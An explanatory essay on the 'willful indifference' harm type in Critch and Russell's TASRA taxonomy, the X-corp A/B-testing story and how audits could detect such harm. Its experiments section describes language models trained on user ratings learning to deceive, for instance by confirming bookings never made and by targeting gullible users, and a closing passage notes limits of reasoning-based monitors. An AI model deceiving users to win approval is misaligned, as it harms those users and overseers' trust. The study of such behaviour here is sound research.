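# Willful indifference in the TASRA taxonomy: AI developers who foresee a harm and carry on

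## How TASRA defines willful indifference

Willful indifference is one of six types of harm in *A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (TASRA), a June 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. It covers developers who expect their AI system to do substantial harm and don't aim at that harm, but carry on because the system brings them something else, such as profit or influence. Critch and Russell call such harms "willfully accepted side effects of other goals".

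Critch and Russell were both at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time. Russell co-wrote the best-known university textbook on AI, and Critch studies how groups of people can safely hand over tasks to AI systems. Their paper is about societal-scale harm, which means harm to a whole society, or harm to individuals that is widespread enough to amount to the same thing. Its stories include mass anxiety, unemployment and more frequent wars, and the most extreme harm is human extinction. Critch and Russell sort these harms by accountability rather than by the kind of damage: who caused the harm, whether they acted as one group, and whether they acted deliberately. Two of the paper's stories, one about a decline in people's mental health and the other about a decline in world trade, belong to the same type.

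The paper came out of a public argument about whether AI could cause extinction. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many prominent AI scientists signed it. Andrew Ng (2023), a well-known machine learning researcher, replied in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to newsletter readers. Ng wrote that AI had risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, but could not see how it might lead to extinction, and promised to talk to people who thought they could. Ng and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, then made a video asking for concrete cases of harm. Critch (2023), in *TASRA*, a post that announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, gave their exchange as part of the reason for writing it. Critch also hoped to persuade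 a wider public that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks, and called the paper's decision tree its most important figure.

### The model from safety engineering

The tree is modeled on fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method for NASA engineers. The analyst picks one undesired event, the "top event", and works backward through its causes. Logic gates join causes to effects. An OR gate passes a fault upward if any event below it happens, and an AND gate does so only if they all happen.

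Take a metal press that crushes a worker's hand, and call this event D. For D to happen there must be a hand under the press (A), together with either a worker who hits the button too early (B) or a button that sticks (C). In Boolean algebra, where multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or", that is

D = A · (B + C)

The smallest sets of faults that are enough to cause the accident are {A, B} and {A, C}. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. A more reliable button deals with only one of them, while a guard that keeps hands out of the press deals with both by removing A.

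A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce a single event. TASRA's tree starts from a harm, real or imagined, and sorts it by the people behind it. Critch and Russell take from fault tree analysis the aim of leaving nothing out, but the engineers Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that the faults in a fault tree "are not exhaustive", since the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. TASRA's completeness therefore has to come from the form of its questions.

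### Five questions and six types

The tree has five yes-or-no questions, and each comes up only if the answer to every earlier one was yes.

| Question | Answer that settles the type | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Did one unified group create the technology? | No | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: many creators contribute and none is uniquely accountable |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact? | No | Type 2, "bigger than expected": a research product leaks, say, or a small project spreads far beyond its makers' plans |
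| Did they expect a substantial risk of harm? | No | Type 3, "worse than expected": a system meant to have a large effect turns out to be dangerous |
| Did they intend the harm? | No | Type 4, willful indifference: the creators allow the harm as a side effect of another goal |
| Are they state actors? | No | Type 5, criminal weaponization: criminals or terrorists use AI to do harm on purpose |
| Are they state actors? | Yes | Type 6, state weaponization: states do so, for example in war |

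Harm is therefore classed as willful indifference after three yes answers and one no. The type covers governments as well as companies, because the question about states applies only to intended harm. If a ministry automates its welfare payments to save money, knowing that the software will wrongly cut off a great many families, the harm belongs to Type 4, just as it would if a company had done it.

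The tree assigns every harm a type, and never more than one. At each question before the last, a "no" assigns the harm to a type and a "yes" leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question lead to a type, and each harm follows only one path. Many classifications lack one of these two properties. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 frameworks that list 1,725 risks between them, and observed that many cover a broad range of risks but have overlapping categories, while others are short and leave gaps.

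TASRA sorts every harm using five yes-or-no questions, which makes some of its types very broad. The answers can combine in 32 ways (not all of them sensible), and 16 of these fall under Type 1, because a "no" to the first question makes the other four irrelevant. Type 4 covers two. If five companies each build one part of a harmful system, and all five foresee the harm, it still goes to Type 1, so Type 4 does not include every harm that somebody foresaw. The words "major" and "substantial" also need a threshold, and people will disagree about where to put it, so they may assign the same harm to different types.

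Harms can be divided exhaustively in countless ways, but Critch and Russell think a division is worth having mainly if it reveals unnoticed risks or suggests practical ways to make AI safer. Sorting harms by whether they began on a weekday or at the weekend, for example, would cover every harm but do neither. Their own tree does better because its types call for different remedies. For Type 2, they discuss AI systems that can predict and limit their own impact. For Type 3, they want developers to consider whether people benefit from a product, not only how much they use it. Neither remedy would do much about Type 4, where developers already expect the damage but lack a reason to stop. Critch and Russell look for that reason outside the company.

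TASRA has room for Type 4 because Critch and Russell ask whether a harm was expected (the third question) separately from whether it was intended (the fourth). Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by intent, but they count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a company that foresees harm to its users and a terrorist who wants to kill people both act intentionally, whereas TASRA puts them in different types. TASRA is cruder in another respect, because it has no equivalent of Slattery and colleagues' third category, "other", for risks whose description leaves the intent unclear. Anyone using TASRA's tree must therefore decide whether the developers expected the harm, even when only the developers know.

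### One product, two types

A harm can change type while the software stays the same, because the third question concerns what the developers expect. One of the paper's Type 3 stories is a good test of this. A tech giant with over a billion users releases a tool that reads people's email and drafts their replies. Many users struggle to follow its reasoning, so the company adds a private note explaining each draft. In one example, Julia invites the user to a party at eight, and the tool suggests accepting but asking to arrive at nine. The note explains that the user is meeting Kevin until half past eight and doesn't need to mention this to Julia, who "might be jealous or offended".

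The email helper learns only from whether users send the messages it suggests. Users send more of them when its notes make them nervous, because the helper then seems to be guiding them through a delicate situation. So it learns to write more notes about who might take offence and what to keep quiet. A large part of the population gradually becomes anxious about writing to other people, and easier to offend. It takes years for everyone to notice. Nobody at the company designed this, and the developers later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, which would have measured the effect on people separately from the amount of use.

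The first two answers are yes, because one company made the helper and a company that gives a tool to a billion people can hardly expect a small impact. The third answer is no, because the developers did not expect a substantial risk, so the harm is Type 3.

In an extension of the story, an analyst at the company finds the pattern in the third year, and the managers read the analysis. Use of the helper and the income from it are still growing, and the managers leave the learning signal as it is. From then on the harm is Type 4, because the third answer is yes and the fourth is still no. Nobody at the company wants anxious users, and the managers would be just as happy with calm users who sent as many messages.

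Only the date the company learned of the harm separates the Type 3 years from the Type 4 years. A researcher could not find that date by measuring only the users' anxiety. Classifying the harm correctly would require knowing what the managers read and when they read it.

Critch and Russell clearly have such cases in mind. They introduce Type 4 by remarking that even if some employees detect an impact bigger or worse than expected, a company that already profits from its strategy may find it very hard to change course, unless outsiders might expose it or intervene. "Some employees" is a looser standard than the tree seems to require. The five questions don't specify how many people in a company must expect a harm before "the creators" count as expecting it. The same difficulty arises with X-corp, the fictional company in the paper's only Type 4 story.

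### The forerunner in ARCHES

Critch had worked on a similar tree three years earlier. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dealt only with human extinction, which they chose because it is fairly concrete and most people can agree that it matters. Their central term is "prepotent" AI, meaning a system whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. If humanity also could not survive the change, they call the system misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI.

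Their tree sorts the ways such a system might come into use. If no single team was mainly responsible for developing it, the event is Type 1a. If one team was, it may have failed to recognise that the system would be unstoppable (Type 1b) or unsurvivable (Type 1c). It may also have recognised both but never agreed to the deployment, as in an accident or a theft (Type 1d). In Type 1e, the team recognised both and deployed the system voluntarily.

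Indifference appears only within Type 1e, as one of three reasons given as examples. Indifferent developers don't care whether humanity survives, and they pursue some other goal that inevitably causes human extinction as a side effect. The second example is malice, in which an army or a terrorist group hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies with it. The third is confusion, in which bad moral arguments persuade developers who would normally care about human welfare.

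Critch and Krueger's 2020 report treats competition separately from indifference. It classes "unsafe development races" as a hazardous social condition, one step further back in the chain of causes. Two teams racing for wealth or power may each be tempted to take resources away from safety for fear of losing, even if they know the dangers and care about them. A race raises the odds of every type of risk in the report's tree. For instance, security is harder to maintain in a hurry, and a military group might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

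TASRA's five questions do not mention competition. A company that expects its system to do harm, but continues because a rival would otherwise overtake it, gets the same answers as a company motivated only by greed, so both are classified as Type 4. If the whole industry is held responsible instead, the harm becomes Type 1. Critch and Krueger had described that case too, under Type 1a. Members of several groups may be aware of where their combined work is leading and still have local incentives to continue, much as countries continue to emit carbon.

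Critch and Russell made two other changes that matter more for the idea of indifference. They split the voluntary cases by intent, putting malice in Types 5 and 6 and indifference in Type 4. Confusion got no type of its own, and developers who expect the harm but have talked themselves into accepting it would presumably count as Type 4. Critch and Russell also widened the subject from extinction to societal-scale harm. In 2020 Critch and Krueger held that the AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten human existence, so an indifferent developer in their sense was still hypothetical. Under TASRA's definition, a company that knowingly lets a popular product damage its users' mental health already counts as indifferent.

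## The X-corp story and the argument for outside accountability

Critch and Russell tell only one story about Type 4, "Harmful A/B Testing." In it, a tech company called X-corp relies on an automated system for much of its effort to attract more users. The system runs A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. It tries new settings, keeps the ones that attract more users, and starts again from there.

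After enough rounds, the system learns that it can attract users by causing them to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Critch and Russell don't name the product, but a scheduling app would fit. Suppose one version prompts people to send far more meeting requests, each with a deadline. Their colleagues can't keep up, and the easiest way to cope is to install the app, which sorts the requests automatically. The new users then swamp other colleagues. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more worth having as more people have it. A telephone becomes more worth having because you can call more of your friends, whereas X-corp's product does so because it gets harder to manage without it.

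The tests measure only the number of users, so the system keeps a version that brings in 3% more users even if it leaves everyone slightly worse off. This harm can happen without anyone designing it or even noticing it. X-corp's user base grows rapidly and the company earns a lot of money.

Some employees complain that X-corp has inadequate checks on whether its testing actually benefits users. Critch and Russell write that it "never seems to be a convenient time" for major changes to an already profitable strategy, though they describe no outright refusal. One employee then gets an outside nonprofit to audit the ethics of the company's use of AI. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system, so they have no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. No regulation requires X-corp to make the system intelligible to them, and opponents of the audit argue that no existing technology could do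 so. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp continues to expand its user base and harm its users.

### The same mechanism in "The Corrupt Mediator"

Critch and Russell borrow the mechanism from "The Corrupt Mediator", one of their Type 3 stories. A new company, Mediation.AI, releases software that helps large institutions negotiate when they have more correspondence than they can manage. Many neighboring governments use it to work out laws and treaties. The software learns to increase engagement, which its makers treat as a sign of good performance. It settles one short-term dispute after another, which relieves the officials, but the agreements between their governments grow steadily more complex. Eventually the governments depend on it to handle foreign affairs. International trade goes into a long decline that no country can negotiate its way out of alone, and wars become more frequent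 because countries have less reason to cooperate.

TASRA calls this racketeering. A system that learns from engagement can increase it by creating new problems for its users, who then rely on it more. It might weaken the users or raise what other people expect of them, as the scheduling app does. In an ordinary protection racket, the racketeer knows he is causing the harm. Nobody at Mediation.AI knows or raises the alarm, whereas some employees at X-corp do complain. Their complaints are the main reason to put the Mediation.AI story in Type 3 and the X-corp story in Type 4.

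X-corp's motive is profit. No rival appears in the story, and nothing in it suggests that the company would fail if it changed course. Competition causes the harm in a different story, "The Production Web", which belongs to Type 1. Several companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that automate everything undercut firms that keep human workers. Almost every company either automates fully or fails. Some of the automated firms come to trade mainly with each other and need nothing from people, and they eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live. A firm that held back would only have been replaced by another. An order to one company could end the harm at X-corp, whereas the Production Web would need rules for whole industries. Auditors fail in both stories. In the Production Web, the automated firms leave no records that a person can easily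 read.

### Four premises

Critch and Russell use X-corp to argue that better methods of building safe AI will not be enough. They make the argument in ordinary prose, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Methods for building safe and beneficial AI do not help if a company is free to ignore them.
2. People inside a company rarely manage to change a profitable strategy unless outsiders might expose it or intervene.
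3. Outsiders need evidence before they can do either.
4. An opaque system yields no evidence, and the company will leave it opaque unless the law requires otherwise.

If all four are true, somebody outside the company needs a legal right to find out what its AI is doing to people.

An unused method clearly protects nobody. The claim about insiders is empirical, and the paper supports it with a story. Kolt (2024), a law review article, gives two reasons to believe it. AI labs are under pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the consequences for society, and they are unlikely to bear the harm their systems cause to society. The second reason applies directly to X-corp, which collects the income from its growth while its users put up with the trouble. Employees can also resign or go to a journalist. Customers can often discipline a company by leaving, but a network effect like X-corp's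 makes that difficult, because people who leave lose the tools and still have the problems.

How much evidence outsiders need depends on who has the burden of proof. X-corp's auditors have to show that the company did something wrong, so the company benefits if they can't understand its system. Makers of new drugs, by contrast, must show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Under a similar rule, X-corp could not have passed just because its system was impossible to understand.

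The last premise is the weakest because it conflates two things an auditor might want to know, how a system works and what it does to people. Regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials had shown their effects on patients. An auditor might similarly compare X-corp's users with a control group without understanding the testing system, although X-corp would have to allow the comparison.

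The story also assumes that no regulation covers the case. Critch and Russell observed in 2023 that tech companies mostly followed their own internal policies, with little outside oversight of how their algorithms affected people. They noted privacy laws in the European Union and California as exceptions, and warned that rules adopted in only a few places might move harmful algorithms elsewhere rather than stop them. The EU has since passed many more laws, including the AI Act. Even so, *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds that EU rules mainly target technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals. Collective harms from AI largely fall outside these categories. X-corp's harm could easily do the same, since each user suffers only a little and the content may be entirely legal.

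### Remedies

Critch and Russell want safe methods to become worldwide industry standards that companies cannot ignore. Professional codes, regulators, political pressure and laws would help enforce them. Companies with large numbers of users would keep accounts of how their products affect those users' well-being, much as they do for their finances. They would also face continual examination of their effect on people and society, as food and drug companies do. Critch and Russell regard this as chiefly a social problem and assign the academic side to social scientists.

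Critch and Russell develop the comparison with food elsewhere in the paper, using the example of lead. A little lead in one meal is imperceptible, but over many meals it can damage a person's mental health, and in a whole population the damage can weaken institutions. Diners can't detect the lead themselves, so a regulator tests the food. X-corp's users are in much the same position, because each extra problem looks like an ordinary annoyance. Testing an algorithm this way would require a standard description of it. They suggest starting from Unified Modeling Language (UML), a system of diagrams that software engineers use to show how the parts of a program fit together, including where people interact with it.

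Outside oversight of X-corp would need to be continual because its product changes with every round of tests. The version an inspector approved in January would no longer exist by June. For harms that become apparent only after release, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a system for reporting adverse events, like those long used in healthcare and transportation. That would help where people can recognize an injury and trace it to its source, but X-corp's users would probably blame each other. As far as they can tell, their colleagues send too many requests and X-corp helps them cope. The company would need to measure well-being directly, since it might receive very few complaints.

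The remaining remedy is interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. Critch and Russell say that a company's staff must be able to understand what its automated systems are doing and then explain it to outsiders. They call for alternatives or refinements to deep learning that perform as well and are easier to understand. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterward, and that this may reduce performance very little. The industry has not adopted this approach, and the leading AI systems are still deep neural networks.

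Interpretability is useful even if an auditor can measure harm without understanding the system. A survey of X-corp's users might show that they are worse off, but not whether anyone at the company could have known why. If the staff could read the system's strategy, they would find it much harder to claim ignorance. Critch and Russell make this point when they write that interpretable systems leave "morally indifferent creators" fewer chances to "look the other way".

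### What X-corp knew

A company that avoids checking for harm is hard to place in TASRA's decision tree. The tree puts a harm in Type 4 only if the creators expect a substantial risk, and it is not obvious that X-corp does. The employees complain about missing checks but don't report a harm. They suspect that nobody knows whether the product benefits people, and the auditors do not find out either. Critch and Russell tell readers that X-corp is harming its users, but no character in the story clearly knows this. If the managers sincerely believed that all those new users were happy, the harm would be Type 3, "worse than expected".

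Whether a harm counts as Type 4 depends on whose beliefs count as the company's. If one worried employee were enough, nearly every harmful product from a large company would be Type 4, since somebody usually has doubts. If only the chief executive counted, a company could stay out of Type 4 by keeping bad news from one person. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. By that rule, X-corp might know something that no person there knows. One analyst might see that users are causing each other more trouble, and an engineer might see which settings do best in tests, but neither might connect the two. Expecting a harm is different from knowing facts that point to it, and it seems strange to say a company expects something when nobody in it has put the facts together. The most natural reading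 of "the creators expect" is that the people with the power to change the system expect the harm, whether they worked it out themselves or heard it from their staff.

Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", even if they aren't certain that anyone will get hurt. TASRA's third question sets a similar threshold, since it is only about a substantial risk. X-corp's managers would meet it if the complaints had convinced them that the danger was real.

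Willful blindness covers people who avoid finding out. The US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. A lower court thought the subsidiary's deliberate indifference to a known risk that SEB held a patent was enough. The Supreme Court instead required that defendants believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The subsidiary lost even under this stricter test, because hiding the copying from its lawyer was such an action.

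X-corp's managers would have a better defense. Putting off a check until a more convenient time is not clearly a deliberate action to avoid knowledge, and the complaints may never have made them think harm was highly probable. Their defense would be weaker if they had canceled a study of user well-being because they feared what it would show. Despite its name, willful indifference requires less than willful blindness does.

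TASRA still needs something like the legal doctrine. If only actual expectations count, managers who pay for a study that predicts harm move their company from Type 3 to Type 4, while managers who never ask can go on calling the harm unexpected. A sensible fix would be to count a harm as expected if the AI's creators thought it likely and deliberately avoided checking. The Type 4 label would then apply to some companies that now escape it, though perhaps not to X-corp.

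### Accepted risk and indifference

The label also covers developers who are not indifferent. Suppose a company expects its driving software to prevent 20,000 road deaths a year and to cause 2,000 others. It works hard to reduce the 2,000, publishes the figures, and releases the software because the benefits seem much greater. The company is a single group, expects a major impact, foresees substantial harm, and does not want anyone to die. The tree therefore classifies the 2,000 deaths as Type 4, the same type as harm done by a company that does not care about its users.

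Recklessness in the Model Penal Code requires the risk to be unjustifiable as well as substantial, but TASRA has no such condition. Critch and Russell seem to have a narrower idea in mind when they introduce the type, describing creators who are "unconcerned" about the moral consequences of their technology. However, the decision tree includes no question about concern, so a conscientious developer can give the same answers as a callous one.

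One argument for keeping the type broad is that callous companies can also claim to have weighed the costs and benefits, and outsiders can't check the claim without the evidence that Critch and Russell want companies to provide. Another is that whether a risk is justifiable is a moral question, so adding it to the tree would make the classification depend on the classifier's values. However, developers who openly admit to a risk place themselves in Type 4, and an accusatory name gives them a reason to say less. The name "accepted harm" would describe everything in the category without accusing anyone, and indifference could then be established from a company's conduct.

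X-corp raises the opposite doubt, because its harm may be worse than a side effect. A factory that pollutes a river would make just as much money if the pollution vanished, but X-corp's growth depends on the problems its users create for each other. Moral philosophers separate these cases with the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a foreseen harm if the good is weighty enough to justify it, but never a harm used as a means to a goal. Managers who understood X-corp's system and left it running would be using harm as a means, even if they would have preferred to grow some other way. On a strict view they would intend the harm, which would move the story from Type 4 to Type 5, next to terrorism. Critch and Russell avoid this result because they use "intend" in its everyday sense, in which X-corp wants customers and does not want them to suffer.

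### How the MIT repository classifies it

Slattery and colleagues count expected outcomes as intentional in their AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at MIT. Under that definition, any harm that X-corp's managers expected should count as intentional. However, the examples that accompany the definition suggest a narrower meaning, because they involve AI systems that somebody has deliberately programmed to deceive people or show bias.

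Slattery and colleagues quote part of TASRA's description of Type 4 in their account of "competitive dynamics", the category for developers who release unsafe systems in a race for advantage. The public database has only one TASRA entry in that category, so it is almost certainly willful indifference. The entry is coded "unintentional", although the repository's own definition implies the opposite. This may be because a single reviewer coded each risk and tried to follow the original wording instead of inferring intent, and Critch and Russell write that the creators in Type 4 do not intend the harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would assign the same codes. The category is also questionable, since X-corp has no competitors in the story.

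Other classifications also divide harms in two. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a Georgetown University report based on more than 200 real cases, groups six mechanisms of harm as intentional or unintentional. This kind of division has no separate category for harm that people foresee but do not want, so coders have to choose one of the two. Their choice can have practical effects, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends the database to auditors and regulators as a common frame of reference. A regulator who searched it for intentional harms would miss willful indifference, even though the developers expected the damage.

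## Experiments and audits: can the harm be learned, and can it be detected?

The X-corp story depends on two technical claims: that a system rewarded for growth can learn to harm people even though nobody designed it to, and that auditors who can't understand the system will find no evidence of the harm. Experiments support the claim about learning fairly well. The claim about auditors is weaker because they can measure harm without understanding the system. They can still miss it if they run the wrong test.

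### Learning to harm users

Chatbot companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, which gives them an incentive to train on those ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model might learn from such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then used the new version in the next round.

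In one setting, the chatbot talked to simulated users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed out of the user's sight. The simulated users liked encouragement and disliked hearing about errors. Nobody told the model to encourage bad habits or to lie, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them and confirming bookings it had never made.

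Williams and colleagues then changed the drugs-and-theft setting so that only 2% of users were gullible and rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background, and it gave everyone else appropriate answers. An average across all users would hide this almost completely, because even if every gullible user got harmful advice, the overall rate would be only 2%. The model also scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

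The obvious fixes worked poorly. Safety examples did little to prevent the harmful advice, even at 75% of the training data, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped more, but in the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips.

The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers chose settings where harmful replies would earn good ratings. It is therefore strong evidence that training will produce harmful strategies when they earn good ratings, but weak evidence about how often real people would rate them well.

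In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a procedure closer to X-corp's, since their training loop is almost an A/B test. A language model writes two versions of a message, 20 simulated people choose between them, and the majority's choice becomes training data. The messages were sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told them to stay truthful. One training method used only the winning messages, and the other also taught the model to predict what the audience would think.

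The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. In the best case, the simulated audience preferred the new version's messages 57.5% of the time. A separate model checked all the messages for problems, and these are the percentages it flagged before training and after training with audience predictions:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
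| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and the most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, so gaining an audience doesn't always require more disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. The run with the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

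El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. So the gain in persuasion carried over to humans, though the study didn't measure whether the descriptions misled anyone.

### Products that people would pay to remove

Neither experiment includes a network effect like X-corp's. The best evidence for something like it comes from economics. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real money at stake.

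On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They wanted only $39 if the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to deactivate, and they would pay $24 to have all the participants, themselves included, deactivate together. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would pay $6 in the third. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist. They found no such trap for map apps, which only 5% of the students wanted to be rid of.

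The students had some reason to take the question seriously, because the joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*). But their answers were not fully consistent. When choosing between sums of money and deactivation, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may also feel more social pressure than older people. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result, because they founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

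A trap can arise without any algorithm learning to create one, since people may fear missing out on anything popular. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can also raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, which is X-corp's strategy. They give the examples of TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts, and X (formerly Twitter), which blocks full threads. Neither example shows that a system discovered the tactic by itself. The evidence for X-corp's mechanism is therefore split between evidence that training can find harmful ways to please an audience and evidence that a product can grow by making life worse for nonusers.

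### How an A/B test can miss the harm

TikTok seemed to be worth $55 to its users when the researchers asked students about deactivating alone, but its value was negative when they asked about everyone deactivating together. An A/B test can mislead in the same way, because it usually assigns versions to people one at a time.

Suppose X-corp's scheduling app has 1,000 users and gives a new version, B, to a random half of them. Each person with version B causes 0.2 problems a week, or one every five weeks, for other users at random. Nobody with the old version causes any. The 500 people with version B cause 100 problems a week between them, and these fall on all 1,000 users alike. The average user in either half therefore suffers 0.1 problems a week:

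measured effect = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

If X-corp then releases version B to everyone, 1,000 people will cause 200 problems a week. Each user will go from suffering no problems to suffering 0.2 a week, or one every five weeks, yet the test shows no harm. Running the test on a million users would only give X-corp the same wrong answer more precisely.

An ordinary experiment assumes that the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. Social products break that assumption by design, a problem statisticians call interference. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give an example from a US election, when Facebook let people tell their friends they had voted. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of the direct effect alone would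 have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

X-corp can solve this by assigning versions to whole groups of people who mostly deal with each other. Suppose the 1,000 users live in ten separate towns of 100, and five of the towns get version B. People in those five towns suffer 0.2 problems a week and people in the others suffer none, so the test measures the true effect. Real towns have some contact with each other, but if one problem in ten went to a random user in any town, the averages would be 0.19 and 0.01, and the measured effect would be 0.18, still close to the true one. The main drawback is that X-corp would be comparing ten towns instead of 1,000 people, so it would need more towns or a longer test to tell a modest harm from chance. Someone must also record the problems, because a test that counts only new users will miss them however X-corp assigns the versions.

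Companies already run tests of this kind. *The Tort of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Konstantino, New York University Law Review, 2024) describes "network-testing", which puts people who influence each other in the same group, and experiments that switch a whole market back and forth between versions of a product. An auditor could ask X-corp to run either test and add a weekly question about how much trouble other people's requests had caused.

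The arithmetic also shows a gap in the X-corp story. If problems drive people to use the app more, the extra use falls equally on both halves of an ordinary test, just as the harm does, so X-corp's system would measure no advantage in version B. It could learn the strategy only if it could credit version B with the growth, perhaps by tracing each new customer to the colleague whose requests drove them to sign up, or by comparing towns. X-corp would then already hold data on how its users affect each other, and its managers would find it hard to say that nobody could have known.

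Version B might also win because people who send more requests spend more time in the app. A test that rewards time spent would favor version B without showing the trouble it causes recipients. Managers who saw only those results might honestly expect no harm, which would make the case Type 3.

Even a well-designed audit may find little if it starts late, because taking a product away doesn't always undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing a language app by making its long-time users stop for a week. They would hardly forget any vocabulary, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. The product may also change during the study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run controlled trials of whether AI helps people perform tasks. The researchers concluded that models changing mid-trial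 are a largely new problem, and that interference is an old one whose standard remedies are inadequate when the product is a language model. Their proposed solutions include keeping fixed versions for testing and releasing products in phases, and X-corp would have to do something similar.

### Test records as evidence of knowledge

Konstantino argues that records of A/B tests could help people who sue social media companies over harmful designs. Under the version of American product liability law that the essay focuses on, plaintiffs usually have to show that the company could reasonably have used a safer design. A version rejected after an A/B test is one the company has already built and tried on real users. The records might also show that the company knew about a harm. Because the company assigned the versions to users at random, the records could also help prove that the design caused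 the harm.

Konstantino cites a Facebook experiment from February 2018 that showed some people a roughly chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. Within ten days, the company's measure of "meaningful social interaction" had fallen by 20% and time spent on video by 6%. Facebook never gave the chronological feed to everyone. Instagram also tested hiding the number of likes on posts, after its chief executive expressed concern about the app's role as an arbiter of approval. Instagram later restored the counts, and leaked documents indicated that the test had reduced advertising revenue and use of the app.

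These records are good evidence that the companies had alternatives and knew what they would lose by adopting them. They are weaker evidence that the companies knew about a harm, because the figures from the Facebook test measure engagement, not how people felt. A company can also argue that an alternative wasn't reasonable if it made the product much less useful. Even a test that measured well-being would give only an average effect, which doesn't establish that the design injured a particular plaintiff.

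Interference makes the records even less reliable. If X-corp had measured problems in an ordinary A/B test, it would have recorded exactly no difference between the versions, and its lawyers could present that as proof that version B was safe. Anyone who relies on such records needs to find out how the company assigned users to versions as well as what it measured.

### Whether anyone can read the system

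The opponents of X-corp's audit claim that no technology could make its testing system intelligible. Researchers still can't fully explain how a large neural network produces its outputs, and two leading teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

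Partial understanding has become more useful in the meantime. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey sees the work as urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning will miss more.

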